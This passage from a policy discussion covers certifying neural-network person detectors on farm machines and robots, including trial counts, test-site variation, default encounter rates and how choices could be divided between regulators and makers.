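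Regulators could not test every network on the same secret set of images, because a network's results depend on the camera, its height and its lens. Images from a cab roof 3 m above the ground would be of little use for testing a robot with a camera at knee height. A common test would have to stage encounters with the complete machine. Test sites would also have to vary the dummies, clothing and backgrounds, or developers would soon train their networks to recognise the ones used in the test, as the network at Aarhus recognised the barrel.

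Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each of five postures would take about 15,000 trials in total, without a miss. At five minutes each, they would take 1,250 hours for one machine and one version of its network.

A safety argument specific to the machine can justify less demanding requirements for its detector. The maker of an orchard robot, for example, could show that the robot travels slowly, stops on contact and works behind a locked gate. This approach is better for conditions that differ between machines. But it lets the maker choose the encounter rate, the hard cases and the acceptable risk, all of which affect whether its product passes. Without common criteria, two notified bodies could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

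The most workable solution would divide these choices between regulators and makers. Regulators would set the tolerated number of dangerous misses per hour, because the people at risk include walkers and children who have no say in the maker's decision. They would also set the postures and body sizes that every detector must detect, the number of trials for each, and which trials to repeat after retraining. Makers would justify the machine's speed, its operating conditions and any additional protection.

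Regulators could publish cautious default encounter rates for settings such as a fenced orchard or a field with a footpath, and a maker could use a lower rate if it had measured one. Setting those defaults would require surveys of how often people enter working fields. The European Commission's current study of machinery accidents will not provide this information, because its data come mainly from the workplace and the Commission could not include the European database of other injuries, whose structure was incompatible.
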